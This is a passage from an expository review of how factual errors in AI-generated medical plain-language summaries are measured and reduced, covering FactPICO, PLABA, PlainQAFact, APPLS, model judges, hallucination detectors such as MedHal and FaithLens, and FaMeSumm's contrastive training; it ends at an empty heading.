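*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) sorts errors by the kind of edit that produces them. An insertion adds information not in the source, a deletion removes information, and a substitution changes it. In the invented discharge note, the bad cold is an insertion, the missing X-ray appointment is a deletion, and the reversed lisinopril instruction is a substitution. These categories roughly match unsupported content, omission and contradicted content, although a substitution can change the meaning without contradicting the source outright.

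Annotators grade each sentence three times, once per category. A 0 means no change or a trivial one, a 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, and a 2 means the main idea is lost. A separate label marks gibberish. Correct definitions and invented information both count as insertions, so a high insertion rate isn't necessarily bad.

The data were almost entirely Wikipedia and news, not medicine. The team took sentence pairs from Wikilarge, which matches English Wikipedia with its Simple English edition, and from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals rewrote at easier reading levels. They also ran several simplification models on the same sentences. Three crowd workers graded each pair, and the majority grade counted. These are some of the results, as the percentage of sentences with grade 1 and grade 2:

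| | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikilarge references | 6.3 / 0.3 | 18.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 0.9 |
| Access (model) on Wikilarge | 8.2 / 0.9 | 34.9 / 5.7 | 18.6 / 8.2 |
| Newsela references | 20.2 / 11.1 | 40.8 / 42.9 | 3.8 / 0.8 |
| Dress (model) on Newsela | 0.0 / 0.0 | 29.2 / 32.1 | 6.5 / 15.9 |
| T5 (model) on Newsela | 9.6 / 7.0 | 43.7 / 26.9 | 5.9 / 0.0 |

By these grades, 43% of the Newsela references lost the main idea of the original sentence. This figure is partly an artefact, because the editors rewrote whole articles and often moved a detail to a neighbouring sentence. Substitutions were rare in the references but more common in the outputs of most models, so Devaraj and colleagues concluded that the models introduce them rather than simply learning them from the data. If that is right, cleaning the references could reduce insertions and deletions but might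 do little about reversed instructions.

A good metric's score should fall as errors get worse, so its correlation with error severity should be strongly negative. SARI's correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.27, depending on the model, the dataset and the error category. BERTScore, calculated between the source and the output, did well on deletions (−0.75), less well on insertions (−0.40) and poorly on substitutions (−0.13). Its score would probably fall for the missing X-ray but not for the lisinopril error.

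The team checked only ten medical outputs, from a BART model trained on Cochrane reviews. All ten left something out, five added something and two changed the meaning. Three had at least one grade 2 error. In one source, there was "no difference" in operating time or complication rates between two kinds of surgery, but the model wrote that there was not enough evidence to tell. A single linguistics student graded the outputs, so the counts are only a rough indication.

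### What the FactPICO raters checked

A summary of a clinical trial can contain no false statements and still omit what the researchers compared. *FactPICO* therefore bases its ratings on the four parts of a trial known as PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparator (the alternative treatment or placebo) and the measured outcome.

The team chose 115 abstracts of randomised trials, excluding any that had a human-written plain-language summary in PubMed, since the models might have seen it in training. GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama-2 and Alpaca, each wrote a plain-language summary of every abstract, for a total of 345.

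One abstract describes a trial of NicVAX, a vaccine against nicotine. The population was 301 smokers, the intervention was four or five injections over six months, the comparator was a placebo, and the outcome was eight weeks without smoking. Of the vaccinated smokers with the strongest antibody response (the top 30%), 24.6% managed this, compared with 12.0% on placebo. In GPT-4's version, reprinted on a *FactPICO* poster, people who produced many antibodies "were more successful in quitting smoking". This version omits the placebo, so readers cannot tell who these people did better than. They would also not learn that about three quarters of the strongest responders did not manage eight weeks.

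Two fifth-year medical students rated each PICO element from 1 to 4:

- 4: mentioned and accurate
- 3: somewhat inaccurate or vague
- 2: severely inaccurate, or missing critical details
- 1: missing

The raters used a similar scale for the trial's reported results. They also highlighted any added information and judged whether it was correct. They wrote a short reason for every rating and sometimes expressed doubt. One rater accepted a description of two painkilling injections although it left out a drug that both groups received, because the omission did not seem very important.

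On this scale, leaving out the comparator costs more than describing it with severe errors. The ratings therefore measure completeness as much as faithfulness.

### Why the model that copied most came first

| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert rating (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Length in tokens (abstracts: 344) | 171 | 163 | 116 |
| Overlap with the abstract (ROUGE-L) | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
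| Change in reading grade | +0.6 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| False additions | 8 | 53 | 57 |
| Summaries with a false addition | 7% | 31% | 38% |
| Contradictions | 11 | 16 | 36 |

Alpaca had the best ratings on every element, but it made fewer errors largely because it simplified little. It mostly deleted sentences and copied the rest, and its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts. Llama-2's low ratings may partly reflect length, since its summaries were the shortest and omissions lower the rating.

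The comparison also has a design weakness because the models used different prompts and decoding settings, which may account for some of the difference in false additions. The prompts for GPT-4 and Llama-2 asked for an explanation that a fifth grader (a child of about ten) could understand, while Alpaca's asked for a text that was easier for non-native speakers of English. Alpaca also used greedy decoding, whereas the other two sampled at a temperature of 1. In a summary of a trial of morphine injections for arthritic knees, GPT-4 added that an injection could help "granny or grandpa", and a prompt about a fifth grader makes such a sentence more likely. The rater called the sentence bad advice, even though it was technically true.

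Other false additions presented a study's aim as a finding. One study aimed to test whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2's summary contained the claim that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", with no mention of the rats. But many additions were correct and useful. The raters accepted "wisdom teeth" for "third molars" and an explanation of whiplash as an injury from a hard jerk of the head.

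GPT-4 had 45 more false additions than Alpaca but only five more contradictions. Llama-2 had more of both. In one Llama-2 summary, patients needed more pain medicine after a keyhole kidney operation than after open surgery, when in the trial they had needed less than a sixth as much. The contradiction counts are less reliable than the rest because the two raters often disagreed about what was a contradiction.

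### How metrics and model judges compared with the experts

The team then tested whether automatic scores could have replaced the students. Among the existing approaches, GPT-4 as a model judge had the highest rank correlation with the average expert rating across individual summaries, at 0.62. The question-answering metrics QuestEval and QAFactEval both reached 0.41. AlignScore and DAE, which estimate how well the source supports each part of the output, reached 0.35 and 0.22. Three small open models used as judges barely correlated with the expert ratings, at 0.07 to 0.12.

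When GPT-4 first extracted the PICO elements and results from both texts and then compared them, the overall correlation between its ratings and the experts' rose only to 0.63. The correlation increased most for the comparator, from 0.56 to 0.65. It fell from 0.67 to 0.60 for the reported results, perhaps because a result is harder to judge without the surrounding text.

On most metrics, Alpaca had the highest average score of the summarising models, as it had with the experts. This may only be because copied text scores higher. On QAFactEval, which runs from 1 to 5, Alpaca averaged 3.68, GPT-4 1.98 and Llama-2 1.89. The experts saw a bigger gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2 than between Alpaca and GPT-4. QAFactEval's averages follow overlap with the abstract more closely than they follow the experts' ratings, so a developer using it to choose between GPT-4 and Llama-2 would see almost no difference.

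The test did not cover added information, which a metric can check only with outside knowledge. *PlainQAFact* later addressed this gap with a metric built for added explanations.

The model judges also had to give reasons, and these were often worse than the ratings. Mistral tended to describe the patients from the abstract and credit the summary with mentioning them. Llama-2 misread the scale, on which 1 was the best grade, and gave a 4 to summaries that it praised. GPT-4's reasons usually made sense but could be too generous. In one summary, a group "got the medicine before surgery", and the expert objected that this did not clearly mean a small injected dose of ketamine. GPT-4 gave the summary the best grade and claimed that it described the dose and route accurately.

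These judges date from 2023, but *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) concludes from the literature that no single factuality metric has yet proved robust across tasks and domains, especially for subtle errors.

### Three kinds of error in single sentences

*Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* tested models on rewriting single sentences from Cochrane abstracts in plain English, Spanish, French or Farsi. Linguistics students rated 100 outputs from each system without knowing which system had written them. The team divided factual errors into three types. A minor hallucination adds or changes a detail such as a number or date, an extreme hallucination has nothing to do with the source, and a contradiction conflicts directly with it.

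One source sentence gives "rates" of 24.5 for the contraceptive sponge and 10.9 for the diaphragm, without explaining what they measure. They are pregnancy rates, but GPT-3, which was given only this sentence, wrote that a sponge cost 24.5 pounds and a diaphragm 10.9 pounds. The team classed this as a minor hallucination, although the reader loses the finding that pregnancy was more than twice as common with the sponge.

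Copying improved the ratings here too. On a scale from 0 (no factual errors) to 2 (severe errors), GPT-3's Spanish outputs averaged 0.02, but some were word-for-word translations that simplified nothing. In English, GPT-3 averaged 0.33 and the human-written references averaged 0.25. Raters marked down even the references for added and missing information.

### Experts compare models with human writers in PLABA

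Ondov and colleagues compared systems with human writers more directly. For the 2023 round of their shared task, PLABA, they collected 400 abstracts relevant to 40 health questions asked by the public. Systems had to rewrite each abstract sentence by sentence, and could split or drop a sentence but not merge two. Each abstract also had four human versions, three by members of the team and one by a professional science writer.

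The team selected one abstract per question for expert rating. The raters judged simplicity for every sentence, but completeness and faithfulness only for the three sentences in each abstract that were most relevant to the question. They used a three-point scale, which the team converted to 0, 50 and 100. The second round included the human versions, and the raters did not know which texts these were.

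The best system was one of the organisers' baselines. It prompted GPT-3.5 with one sentence at a time, together with the earlier sentences and their simplified versions.

| | Completeness | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 baseline | 98.72 | 96.58 | 91.51 |
| Human version 1 | 92.74 | 93.16 | 97.25 |
| Human version 2 | 96.58 | 97.86 | 96.68 |
| Human version 3 | 96.15 | 94.87 | 90.69 |
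| Human version 4 | 99.15 | 99.15 | 89.62 |
| Average of human versions | 96.16 | 96.26 | 93.56 |

The baseline beat the human average on completeness and faithfulness, but not on simplicity. Its 0.32-point lead on faithfulness is effectively a tie, because with about 120 rated sentences, changing one sentence's rating by a single step moves the score by about 0.4 points. Other raters had given the same system 94.02 in the first round. Its 2.56-point lead on completeness is more substantial, but the fourth human version still scored higher than the baseline on both measures. That version was also the least simple of the four, and the simplest was the least faithful, so human writers may face the same trade-off as models.

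A system with a high average score can also make a serious error. The same baseline produced the invented results passage about neck and shoulder pain in Japanese women. Ondov and colleagues did not systematically check the outputs for hallucinations, so they could not say how often this happened.

In 2024, raters assessed 19 submissions on all 400 abstracts in a new test set. The most accurate, a BART model trained on Cochrane summaries, scored 97.72 for accuracy but only 48.81 for simplicity. A system built on GPT-4o scored 93.07 for accuracy and 92.32 for simplicity. As in *FactPICO*, the most accurate system simplified very little, but the GPT-4o system scored far higher for simplicity and less than five points lower for accuracy. The scores do not show how much of that accuracy difference came from errors that could harm a patient.

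### How far the raters agreed

| Study | Raters | Coefficient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaraj and colleagues (Wikipedia and news) | Crowd workers | Krippendorff's alpha | Insertion 0.43, deletion 0.64, substitution 0.20 |
| *FactPICO* | Medical students | Randolph's kappa | Population 0.56, intervention 0.80, comparator 0.73, outcome 0.60, reported results 0.47 |
| *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* | Linguistics students | Randolph's kappa | Factuality 0.36 |
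| Ondov and colleagues | Contracted experts | Krippendorff's alpha | Completeness 0.88, faithfulness 0.81 |

Both coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but they define chance differently. If two raters each marked 95% of sentences as free of errors at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of sentences. Krippendorff's alpha accounts for how common each label is, so it would be near 0. Randolph's kappa assumes that both labels are equally likely, so it would be (0.905 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.81. The low alpha for substitutions is partly due to this effect, since most sentences had none. At least two of the three workers gave the same substitution grade in 95% of cases.

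The *FactPICO* raters agreed poorly at first, so the team rewrote the instructions and had the raters discuss their differences. The figures for the PICO elements come from 15 summaries that they rated independently afterwards. They agreed well on whether an addition was correct (0.86), but less well on which sentences contained one (0.65). The figures from Ondov and colleagues are based on only three abstracts. Agreement also depends on the unit being rated, so these values may not apply to the word-by-word labels other teams have used on hospital text.

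### Why the two evaluations look so different

PLABA's results look better than FactPICO's partly because the tasks differed. In FactPICO, GPT-4 had to cut each abstract to about half its length and make it suitable for a child, so it had to leave things out, often including the comparator. The best PLABA baseline, which used GPT-3.5, rewrote every sentence in turn, so it had much less need to drop anything. The models do not explain the difference, since GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5.

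The two teams also counted errors differently. PLABA's scores are averages over sentences, while the *FactPICO* figure of 31% is the share of whole summaries with at least one false addition. A nearly perfect sentence average is compatible with errors in a third of all texts. PLABA's faithfulness score of 96.58 is an average loss of 3.42 points per sentence, so 3.4% of sentences were faulty if they all received the lowest rating, and 6.8% if they all received the middle one. Assuming that errors occur independently, the chance that a ten-sentence abstract contains at least one faulty sentence is 1 − 0.966¹⁰ = 29% at the lower rate and 1 − 0.932¹⁰ = 51% at the higher. The two measures also cover different kinds of error, since PLABA's raters judged explanations of terms separately, as part of simplicity.

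By the same calculation, the human versions would contain about as many faulty texts. The *FactPICO* raters saw no human-written summaries, so their error counts do not indicate whether a person explaining the same trials to a ten-year-old would have made fewer errors.

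## PlainQAFact: an automatic check that allows for added explanations

A plain-language summary of a lung disease trial might define a bronchodilator as a medicine that opens the airways. The trial's abstract probably doesn't contain that definition, because its intended readers already know the word. A metric that checks the summary only against the abstract marks the definition as an error, so adding correct explanations lowers the score.

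This can make human writers look less reliable than language models. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of five language models to check summaries of medical articles, mostly about cancer, against each article's title and abstract. On average, the panel rejected 40.6% of the statements in plain-language summaries by human writers, but only 9.6% of those in scientific summaries by language models.

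### Why the human writers scored worse

The models first broke 226 summaries into 19,646 short statements. The five judges then independently assessed whether the title and abstract supported each statement. A statement counted as a hallucination if at least three judges found it unsupported.

The human and model summaries also differed in topic and source text. The models summarised articles on prostate cancer, while the human summaries came from PLOS and eLife journals and covered any article that mentioned both "cancer" and "patient". The human writers could draw on the full article, whereas the models worked from only the title and abstract. The panel checked all the summaries against the title and abstract, so a correct detail from the body of an article would count as a hallucination.

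The summaries were also meant for different readers. The models' scientific summaries had a median Flesch Reading Ease score of 24.1, compared with 25.5 for the abstracts (higher scores mean easier text). The summaries were no simpler than the abstracts, so there was little reason to add definitions. The 9.6% figure is for these scientific summaries. The team also had models write plain-language summaries, which would have made a closer comparison.

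Stenzl and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from context that the human writers added for lay readers. That is plausible, but their figures do not separate correct explanations from false ones, so the true error rate of the human summaries could be anywhere below 40.6%. The judges were also imperfect. The panel agreed best with human experts (a kappa of 0.67) when four judges had to approve a statement rather than three, and that stricter rule would have raised both hallucination rates. The team concludes that an automatic way to tell acceptable additions from unacceptable ones would help.

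### How PlainQAFact checks a definition

In 2025, *PlainQAFact* tried to allow for added explanations by checking them against different evidence from the rest of the summary. It first classifies each sentence as either a simplification of the source or an added explanation, using a classifier trained on PlainFact, a dataset of sentences from Cochrane summaries labelled by human annotators. It then checks simplifications against the source, and added explanations against relevant passages it finds in outside medical texts.

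The rest of the method is a question-answering metric. The program picks out phrases in the sentence as possible answers and writes a question for each. It then answers the questions from the evidence and compares the two sets of answers.

Suppose the summary contains the sentence "Bronchodilators are medicines that relax the muscles around the airways". One possible answer phrase is "the muscles around the airways", with the question "What do bronchodilators relax?" The abstract does not contain the answer, so a source-only metric would give the sentence a low score. A medical textbook might contain the answer "airway smooth muscle". The two phrases share hardly any words, so they have to be compared by meaning. If the summary had called bronchodilators antibiotics, the textbook's answer to "What are bronchodilators?" would be different and the score would fall.

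The choice of evidence can change a summary's score considerably. Suppose a summary has ten correct sentences, three of which are explanations not found in the source. If a check gives unsupported sentences a zero, the summary can score at most 0.7. The loss could be larger for Cochrane summaries, since Bakker and Kamps' aligner found no matching abstract sentence for about half of the plain-language sentences. *PlainQAFact* reports that its metric judged plain-language summaries more accurately than existing metrics did, and that the existing metrics had most trouble with added explanations.

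The method depends heavily on its first step, the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a definition for a simplification, the program looks for it in the source and raises a false alarm. The opposite mistake is more worrying. In the invented discharge summary, a classifier could easily mistake the bad cold for background. The program would then find in the outside texts that pneumonia often follows a cold, and it might accept a statement about this patient based on a fact about patients in general. This is less of a problem in summaries of research, where most additions are general background.

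The search can also retrieve evidence for the wrong term. A checker that confused a breathing measure with an antibiotic, as the dictionary lookup of Flores and colleagues did, would find good evidence for a false definition. And because the questions come from the summary, the method can't detect omissions such as the missing X-ray appointment.

### Testing metrics with planted errors

Testing a metric on correct sentences can only reveal its false alarms. To find the errors it misses, testers need sentences they know are wrong, and the easiest way to get them is to add errors to good text. Guo, August and colleagues (2023) did this in *APPLS* to test 14 measures of plain-language summaries, including ROUGE, BERTScore, SARI, a question-answering metric, simple measures such as sentence length, and GPT-4 as a judge.

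The researchers started with 6,311 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a plain summary written by an expert. For each pair, they selected the set of abstract sentences that overlapped most with the plain summary, then machine-translated it into German and back to vary the wording. This gave them a test summary whose content they knew. A second set came from 750 abstracts and plain versions in the PLABA collection.

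To test faithfulness, the team made these changes to the test summaries:

- adding between 1 and 5 to a number
- replacing a medical term with a related but wrong one
- replacing a verb with its opposite, or with a synonym as a control
- negating a sentence

In the lisinopril sentence, "Start taking" would be an opposite and "Quit taking" a synonym. A good metric's score should change a lot for the opposite and barely for the synonym. The team also tested completeness, readability and order with other changes, such as deleting sentences, shuffling them, or inserting sentences from unrelated papers. They added up to three correct definitions as well, because a metric for plain language needs to handle them. They applied each change in increasing amounts and checked whether the score moved in the right direction.

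No measure responded properly to all four qualities. ROUGE, BERTScore and the question-answering metric reacted inconsistently to the factual errors. Their scores fell whether the team replaced sentences with simpler or harder ones, so they were reacting to changes in wording. SARI was the only automatic measure that reliably gave simpler text a higher score, but it did not respond to the other changes. GPT-4's ratings tracked completeness, faithfulness and simplicity, but not sentence order. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

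Part of the problem is that most of the established metrics in the test don't use the source. If someone changes a number that the human reference doesn't mention, these metrics have nothing to compare it with.

The planted errors also vary in severity. Adding 3 to a trial's 301 participants changes almost nothing, but adding 3 to a relative risk of 0.31 turns a 69% reduction in risk into a more than threefold increase. The starting texts had flaws too. Two biologists judged that the translation step had kept the facts acceptably intact in only 83% of cases. Because the team averaged scores over thousands of summaries, GPT-4's good result shows that its ratings fall as errors accumulate, but not that it would catch a single reversed instruction in an otherwise accurate text.

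### Should a check accept clinical inference?

Definitions are easy to check against a textbook, but it is harder to judge a conclusion about a particular patient that the source suggests without stating. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that a check should accept such conclusions if a trained clinician would draw them.

The team, from the company Augnito, studied SOAP notes, which doctors use to record a consultation under four headings: what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. A language model wrote notes from 100 consultation transcripts, and a model judge checked them under two sets of instructions. The strict set required the judge to flag anything not said in the conversation. The other set allowed it to accept paraphrases, brand names and reasonable medical inferences,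 and to look up terms in medical databases.

The strict judge flagged 35.2% of the content as hallucinated, and the more lenient judge 9.1%. Human annotators put the figure at 10.4%. Here are some of the verdicts on one note, about a man with burning stomach pain:

| Claim | What the transcript contains | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes lisinopril | He takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Flagged | Accepted |
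| Nausea without emesis | Nausea but no vomiting | Flagged | Accepted |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Typical symptoms, daily ibuprofen and a test for ulcer bacteria, but no diagnosis | Flagged | Accepted |
| Treat any ulcer bacteria without penicillin | A penicillin allergy, but no plan for antibiotics | Flagged | Accepted |
| Alert, in no acute distress | No such description | Flagged | Accepted |
| Consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of referral | Flagged | Accepted |
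| Family history of colorectal cancer | No mention of it | Flagged | Flagged |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | An allergy to penicillin only | Flagged | Flagged |

The penicillin claim is the best argument for leniency. The usual treatment for the bacteria includes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient once got a rash from penicillin. The doctor never said which antibiotics to use, but ruling out penicillin makes the note safer. A model trained to lower its strict hallucination rate would learn to leave the warning out.

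The same note also contains unsupported details that a lenient judge might accept. It gives the man "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. One pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the transcript records only that he smoked for about fifteen years. His total would be 7.5 pack-years at half a pack a day, or 30 at two packs a day. Doctors use this number to decide who should be screened for lung cancer. A judge could easily accept a pack a day as a reasonable inference, and a doctor reading the note would not know that the model had filled in the number without evidence. The note also gives his age as 54, which nobody mentions in the conversation.

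Some of the lenient judge's decisions are doubtful even by its own rules. It could accept "no acute distress" as a standard phrase if the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The referral is good practice, but the doctor didn't plan it. The same sentence in the note also suggests an endoscopy, and the judge is instructed to flag any procedure that the conversation doesn't mention. Both judges agree on the last two claims in the table, but those claims don't appear in the printed note. They are also easy to catch, so they are weak evidence that the lenient judge would catch subtler errors.

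The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% also does not mean that the judge and the humans flagged the same claims, because two checkers can each reject about one claim in ten without rejecting any of the same ones.

There is also evidence that model judges are already too lenient. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models from 2024 to list every error in summaries of non-medical texts, defining an error as anything the source did not support. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.67.

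The errors that all four models missed most often were additions that were true. In one example, the source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. When the team replaced such additions with false ones of the same kind, for example by swapping one British city for another, the judge caught 88.1% of the false ones. The judge seems to have been partly checking the summaries against its own knowledge instead of the source.

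The models' false alarms had different causes. The models often failed to detect that a statement followed from the source, which supports the case for allowing inference. They also reported omissions as errors, against the prompt's instructions.

The tendency to accept true additions is a serious weakness when checking a patient summary. It might lead a judge to accept the invented cold, and permission to infer would make that more likely. Using different rules for different claims would make sense. General statements, such as what a bronchodilator does, can be compared with medical references. Statements about a patient's own history, tests or treatment need support in that patient's record, because medical references don't contain that information. Inferences such as the ulcer diagnosis fall in between, and are less risky in a note that a doctor will review before signing.

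### Detectors trained to find hallucinations

Large model judges are expensive to run on every summary, so some teams train smaller models to do nothing but detect hallucinations. This takes many labelled examples, and experts can't label enough by hand. Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues (2025), in *MedHal*, instead converted existing medical datasets into 828,974 statements labelled true or false, most of them with a source text. They did this in four ways:

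- For exam questions, a language model turned the right answer into a true statement and a wrong answer into a false one.
- For clinical notes, they swapped details such as medicines between patients.
- For summaries of research articles, a language model rewrote one sentence so that it contradicted the article.
- For pairs of sentences that already had labels, they kept the second sentence as true if it followed from the first, and as false if it contradicted it.

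The language model that wrote the statements also checked them, and the team discarded those it classified differently from their labels. Two doctoral students in medical fields then reviewed 100 examples of each type and on average judged 91% of the labels correct. This share was lowest for the exam questions, at 84%.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for text of all kinds that also explains its verdicts. The researchers had a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each pair of document and claim in public datasets. They kept an example only if the verdict matched the known label, the explanation made the smaller model they planned to train more confident of the right answer, and the example as a whole helped that model with at least half of a varied set of other cases. This filtering cut the data from 52,000 examples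 to 28,000.

After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, the team used reinforcement learning. The detector writes several answers to the same case, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The score is

R = R_prediction + R_explanation + R_format

where each part is 0 or 1. The detector earns the first point for a correct verdict and the last for using the required layout. It earns the explanation point if a simpler model, after reading the document, the claim and the explanation, also reaches the correct verdict.

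Suppose the document is the invented discharge note and the claim is that the patient should keep taking lisinopril. The detector might correctly label the claim hallucinated, with the explanation that the doctor has put lisinopril on hold. The simpler model would then probably give the same label, for a total of 3. If the explanation were only that the claim is a poor match for the note, the simpler model might still label the claim as not hallucinated, and the total would be 2. However, an explanation that only stated the correct label could also lead the simpler model to that label and earn the point, which is a flaw in the formula.

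On 12 general tests, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding hallucinated claims and one for finding faithful ones. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 56.3, and the much larger GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 at about 150 times the cost. FaithLens's score fell to 81.2 when it was trained without the filters and to 82.6 when it was trained without reinforcement learning.

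Lamarche and colleagues tested FaithLens on medical text alongside their own detectors. One test was part of MedHal itself. The other three used human labels: summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, clinical notes in which medical students had planted errors, and patient summaries of hospital notes. The last group is of the same kind as the discharge instructions on which another team tried out GPT-4 and MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms. These are the macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

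| Detector | MedHal | Conversation summaries | Notes with planted errors | Patient summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on MedHal | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on MedHal | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| HallOumi-8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| HallOumi-8B, trained on MedHal | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
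| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| FaithLens | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Training on MedHal improved every model in the table on MedHal's own test, but the gains on other test sets were uneven. HallOumi, a general hallucination detector, improved on all three human-labelled sets. Before the training it had labelled nearly every statement in MedHal as true, so part of its improvement may come simply from labelling more statements false. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model, gained 13 points on MedHal but almost nothing elsewhere. Its small changes on the conversation and patient summaries mean little because the margins of error there are about 5 to 7 points.

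The high scores on the notes with planted errors may be misleading. The false examples all contained a mistake about a diagnosis, treatment or cause, while the true examples were random sentences from the notes. A detector could score well partly by noticing which sentences were about diagnosis or treatment.

FaithLens had the best score on the conversation summaries, though its lead over the trained HallOumi is within the margin of error. It had the worst score in the table on the patient summaries, possibly because the detectors classified each patient summary as a whole but classified the conversation summaries one statement at a time. The best detector scored 0.69 on the patient summaries, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing on a balanced set. That is too low to rely on for approving texts without human review.

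The two teams also used different definitions of an error to train their detectors. In FaithLens, a claim is hallucinated if the document contradicts it or can't verify it, so a correct definition that isn't in the document would count as an error. MedHal accepts a statement if either the source or established medical knowledge supports it, which suits added explanations. But when Lamarche and colleagues converted the labelled sentence pairs, they dropped every pair in which the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, and these were the examples of unsupported content. The false statements made from notes and article summaries were also mostly contradictions, so MedHal has many training examples of errors like the reversed lisinopril instruction but very few of errors like the invented cold.

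## FaMeSumm: training on contrasts between faithful and unfaithful summaries

A detector can only find an error after a model has written it. Developers can also use faithful and unfaithful examples earlier, to train the summarisation model. *FAMESUMM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this for medical text, using a contrastive loss that *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) had adapted to news summaries.

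### Comparing whole summaries

Supervised fine-tuning only makes the words of the reference summary more probable. The training data contains no wrong summaries marked as wrong, and Cao and Wang point out that this training doesn't guarantee the model can distinguish a wrong summary from a reference.

The unlikelihood penalties in the Cochrane experiments did mark certain words as unwanted, but many errors don't come down to one bad word. Compare these two sentences:

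> A: You should not take lisinopril until you see your doctor.
>
> B: You should take lisinopril until you see your doctor.

Every word in B also occurs in A, so an unlikelihood penalty on all of B would lower the probability of "You" and "should", which also begin the correct sentence.

A contrastive loss compares whole summaries instead. It needs a set P of faithful summaries and a set N of unfaithful ones for the same source. The model turns each summary into a vector h, by averaging the numbers that its last layer produces at each word. The cosine of two vectors measures their similarity, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The loss is

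L_CL = −(1 / number of pairs in P) × Σ log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_j) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(h_i, h_k) / τ) ]

The outer sum runs over faithful summaries i and j, and the inner sum over every summary k in either set except i. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

Suppose that P contains A and a paraphrase, C, "Lisinopril is on hold until your next visit", and that N contains only B. Before training, A and B might have a cosine similarity of 0.95, because they differ by one word, while A and C have only 0.80. With τ at 1, the value Cao and Wang used, the term for A is −ln[e^0.80 / (e^0.80 + e^0.95)], or about 0.77. If training raises the similarity of A and C to 0.90 and lowers the similarity of A and B to 0.10, the term falls to 0.37. This requires the model to represent the sentence with "not" very differently from the one without it.

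This formula does not include the probability of writing A or B. The model calculates its word probabilities from the same last layer, so a clearer separation there should make B less likely, but the loss does not guarantee it. The evidence from news is encouraging. Cao and Wang trained models on the same unfaithful summaries with each type of loss. The contrastive loss gave a better score on QuestEval, a question-answering metric, in 23 of 28 comparisons. On BBC articles, human judges rated one contrastive model's summaries more consistent with the source than those from ordinary fine-tuning in 31% of cases, and less consistent in 7%.

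### How FaMeSumm builds its sets

Zhang and colleagues first checked 300 medical summaries from existing models and found errors in 47%. The most common type, in 18%, was a stock sentence from the training data. One model wrote "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" where the radiologist had suspected a small amount of fluid around a lung. Other added facts accounted for 14.5%, and missing or extra negations for 3.5%. The team also counted vague summaries as unfaithful. One example, a question about treating vomiting that didn't mention the patient was eight months old, is closer to an omission.

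FaMeSumm includes the reference summary in the faithful set if all its medical terms occur in the source. The rest of the set consists of sentences copied from the source, preferably ones that share a medical term with the reference, and sometimes a version translated into German and back.

A reference that fails the check goes into the unfaithful set. The team makes further unfaithful summaries by altering the reference:

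- replacing a medical term with a random one, or adding a random term at the start or end
- changing a number, such as "5 doses" to "6 doses"
- swapping the named entities with one another
- in Chinese text only, changing "can" to "cannot" or the reverse

The check on references is crude, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a term missing from the source does not prove a reference unfaithful. This could be a serious problem for patient summaries. A reference that explained pneumonia as "an infection of the lungs" might fail the check because the doctor's note never mentions an infection, and the model would learn to treat a helpful explanation as an error.

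FaMeSumm also has a loss term for medical vocabulary:

L_MKI = −b · p

Here b counts how often each word of interest occurs in the reference, and p holds the model's raw scores for all words, averaged over the whole reference. The words of interest are the medical terms, the two words before each one, and negations. In sentence A, they would be "lisinopril", "not" and "take". Because p is an average, the loss term rewards a high score for "not" anywhere in the sentence. This makes the model less likely to drop the word but doesn't teach it where the word belongs.

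The full training loss is

L = L_CE + λ_CL × L_CL + λ_MKI × L_MKI

where L_CE is the ordinary loss on the reference. For one of the models, the team set λ_CL to 1 and λ_MKI to 0.001. The parts can work against each other. When a reference fails the check, the contrastive loss treats it as unfaithful, while the other two terms still train the model to reproduce it and its medical terms.

### Results from metrics and from doctors

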